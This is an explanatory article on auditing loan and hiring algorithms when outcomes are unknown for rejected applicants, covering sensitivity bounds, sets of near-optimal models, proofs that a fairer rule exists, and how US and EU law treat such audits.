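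Rambachan and colleagues applied the method to 372,346 applications for personal loans at Commonwealth Bank of Australia. About a third led to a loan, and 2% of those loans defaulted within five months. Some of the hidden reasons for missing outcomes came from the applicants, who might decline an offer because another bank had made a better one.

They trained a credit score on the funded loans and compared its performance for applicants above and below the median income. The measured prediction error was 24% larger for the lower-income group. That difference could disappear only if unfunded applicants were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as funded applicants with the same features. The score ranked applicants by risk almost equally well in both groups, and with Γ at 1.25 the data no longer showed which group it ranked better, so the ranking comparison was more sensitive to hidden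 information than the error comparison.

The choice of Γ can also affect who gets a loan. If the bank funded the safest third of applicants, switching from the ordinary score to one built for a Γ of 2 would reverse the decision on 10.1% of all applications.

The records can't show whether a Γ of 1.69 is plausible. Monedo's randomly approved borrowers fell behind on payments about 1.7 times as often as its ordinary customers, but this comparison is of little help. The random sample included people whom Monedo would have accepted anyway. Recorded features would also explain part of the difference, and Γ covers only the rest.

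Sometimes a lender has other evidence about rejected applicants, such as whether they defaulted on a credit card. Suppose that the card outcome matches the loan outcome for 90% of accepted people, and that the auditor assumes the same rate for rejected people. If 30% of rejected people defaulted on their cards, between 20% and 40% would have defaulted on the loan.

Loan officers who receive similar applicants can also supply limits without a curve. Suppose three officers handle the same mix of people.

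| Officer | Accepted, repaid | Accepted, defaulted | Rejected | Share of applicants who would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% | 50% | 40% to 90% |
| 2 | 56% | 24% | 20% | 56% to 76% |
| 3 | 60% | 10% | 30% | 60% to 90% |

The true share is the same for all three, so it must be between 60% and 76%. This range is narrower than the one from officer 2, the most lenient, because officer 3 accepted fewer people but found more good borrowers.

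### The range of disparities among good models

A firm whose model has a large disparity may argue that any accurate model would have one. To test this, Coston and colleagues find how much the disparity varies across the "set of good models", meaning all the models that perform nearly as well as the best one.

Suppose the best model is 80% accurate and a court would accept 79%. If the acceptance gaps of models above 79% range from 12 to 31 points, a firm with a gap of 30 points could cut it by more than half and keep its accuracy above 79%. If they range from 28 to 31 points, the firm has a much stronger argument that it needs the gap for accuracy. Coston and colleagues used their framework to audit models and find fairer replacements for credit scoring and for predicting reoffending.

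This analysis assumes that the recorded features explain the past decisions. If loan officers had unrecorded reasons, the measured accuracy of the models would be wrong, and so would the set of good models. The error would be largest for models that accept many people the officers rejected, and these may well be the models that would narrow the gap.

### Proving that a better rule exists

Liu and colleagues ask whether an auditor can prove that a better rule exists without assuming anything about why labels are missing. They judge a rule by its error rate in each of two groups and by the gap between the groups' acceptance rates. An alternative rule is better if it lowers at least one of these three numbers and raises none.

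The auditor can compute the gap in acceptance rates without labels, but not the error rates. The auditor could fill in the missing labels in many ways, which Liu and colleagues call completions, and an alternative rule might beat the current one under some completions but not others. They show that the auditor needs to check only the completion least favourable to the alternative, in which the current rule is right about every person without a label. In that completion, the unlabelled people whom the current rule would accept would all have repaid, and those it would reject would all have defaulted.

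It is enough to check the least favourable completion. If the two rules make the same decision about a person without a label, they are either both right or both wrong, so the label doesn't affect the comparison. If they make different decisions, one is right and the other wrong, and the least favourable completion assigns the label that makes the alternative wrong. No other completion can make the alternative do worse relative to the other rule, so an alternative that wins under this completion wins under all of them.

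Suppose a bank's scoring rule rejects everyone with a short credit history and a steady job. The records come from loan officers, who accepted many of these people. Groups A and B have 1,000 applicants each, and the rule accepts 60% of group A and 30% of group B.

| Short history, steady job | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Officers accepted, repaid | 60 | 110 |
| Officers accepted, defaulted | 20 | 40 |
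| Officers rejected, outcome unknown | 20 | 50 |
| Errors of the current rule, least favourable completion | 60 | 110 |
| Errors if the bank accepted them all, same completion | 40 | 90 |

Accepting all of these applicants removes at least 20 errors in each group, which lowers each group's error rate by at least 2 percentage points. If the unlabelled people would all have repaid, it removes 60 errors in group A and 120 in group B. The acceptance rates rise to 70% and 50%, so the gap between them falls from 30 points to 20. The alternative is therefore more accurate and closer to demographic parity whatever the hidden labels are.

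The example also shows that accepting a kind of applicant whom the current rule rejects is certain to lower a group's errors only if more than half of the group's applicants of that kind were accepted and repaid. At the Australian bank, only a third of all applications led to a loan, so an audit could prove such a reduction only for kinds of applicants that the bank funded much more often than average. Bail records are more promising, because about half of all defendants in New York were released and had no later misconduct.

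Their Theorem 3.1 turns the search for an alternative into a calculation with two unknown numbers, which set the relative weight of the two groups' errors and the weight on the acceptance gap. If the result is zero, the current rule could be the best available under at least one completion. If it is positive, Proposition 3.1 gives a single alternative that lowers the error rate in both groups under every completion and doesn't widen the acceptance gap. With the two error weights adding up to 1, the result is also the largest reduction in errors that any such rule can guarantee to both groups at once. The alternative uses the applicants' features but not their group.

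A result of zero doesn't clear the firm, because a better rule may exist that can't be proved from these records. The least favourable completion fills in the missing outcomes in the way that most favours the firm, including for people it may have refused out of prejudice.

### Where the proof does not apply

The theorem requires the labelled data to include both good and bad outcomes for every combination of features. It doesn't apply to a lender with a fixed threshold, which has no outcomes for applicants below it. The basic comparison still holds, but it treats all of that lender's refusals as correct, so an alternative can gain accuracy only by rejecting people whom the lender now accepts. One-sided records can't be used to prove that a lender would make fewer errors by accepting a kind of applicant it always refuses.

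Liu and colleagues also restrict the result to demographic parity and to classification error, which counts a default and the refusal of a good borrower equally. If a default cost five times as much as refusing a good borrower, the same comparison would require more than 83% of the applicants of a given kind to have been accepted and to have repaid their loans. Equal opportunity is harder to include because its fairness gap would change with how the missing labels are filled in.

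The paper is a preliminary draft from October 2026 and has no empirical application yet. Its finished test for finite samples assumes that recorded features explain which labels are missing. A test that allows for hidden reasons is still in progress. Until it is ready, an auditor can calculate whether an alternative does better in the records but can't calculate a proper margin of error for that result.

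### What the law asks for

Legal rules differ in how much they depend on the missing labels.

| Rule | What it measures | Can one-sided data supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 on hiring tools | Ratio of selection rates between groups | Yes |
| US test for a less discriminatory alternative | Disparity, and how well an alternative serves the firm | The gap in acceptance rates, but usually not accuracy |
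| EU AI Act, Article 15 | An appropriate level of accuracy | Usually not |

Under New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated hiring tool must have an independent auditor examine it each year and publish the results by sex and by race or ethnicity. The main figure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. For the example lender it would be 30/60, or 0.5. The law sets no minimum ratio. The audit doesn't require data on how well the people hired did their jobs, so it can't show whether equally capable applicants had an equal chance.

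American employment law goes further, since even a practice justified by business necessity is illegal if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests. Liu and colleagues still described this as current law in October 2026, but enforcement has weakened. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, though an order can't repeal the statute. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its rules on credit, so lenders can't assume that the employment test applies to them.

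Which disparity an audit should measure is also debatable. Arnold and colleagues argue that the ideal test would compare people from different groups who have the same potential outcome, such as equal productivity or an equal tendency to repay, rather than compare acceptance rates. Making that comparison requires the labels that are missing for rejected people.

The result of a legal challenge then depends heavily on the burden of proof. If a plaintiff had to show that an alternative was as accurate for every possible set of missing outcomes, a firm that accepted fewer people would be safer, because fewer observed outcomes could be used against it. Civil courts normally require only that a claim be more likely true than not, so a plaintiff could use evidence from lenient officers, breakdown values or random test loans.

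The EU AI Act lists hiring and credit scoring among its high-risk uses. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and other articles require technical documentation and logs. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

If the example lender calculated accuracy from accepted applicants alone, it would report 80% for both groups, although the true figures are 78% and 68%. Liu and colleagues warn that documentation based only on observed outcomes may leave out the cases that matter most for policy. Logs would be more useful to an auditor if they recorded which officer handled each application, how the bank chose that officer, and what the officer learned that the scoring model didn't use.
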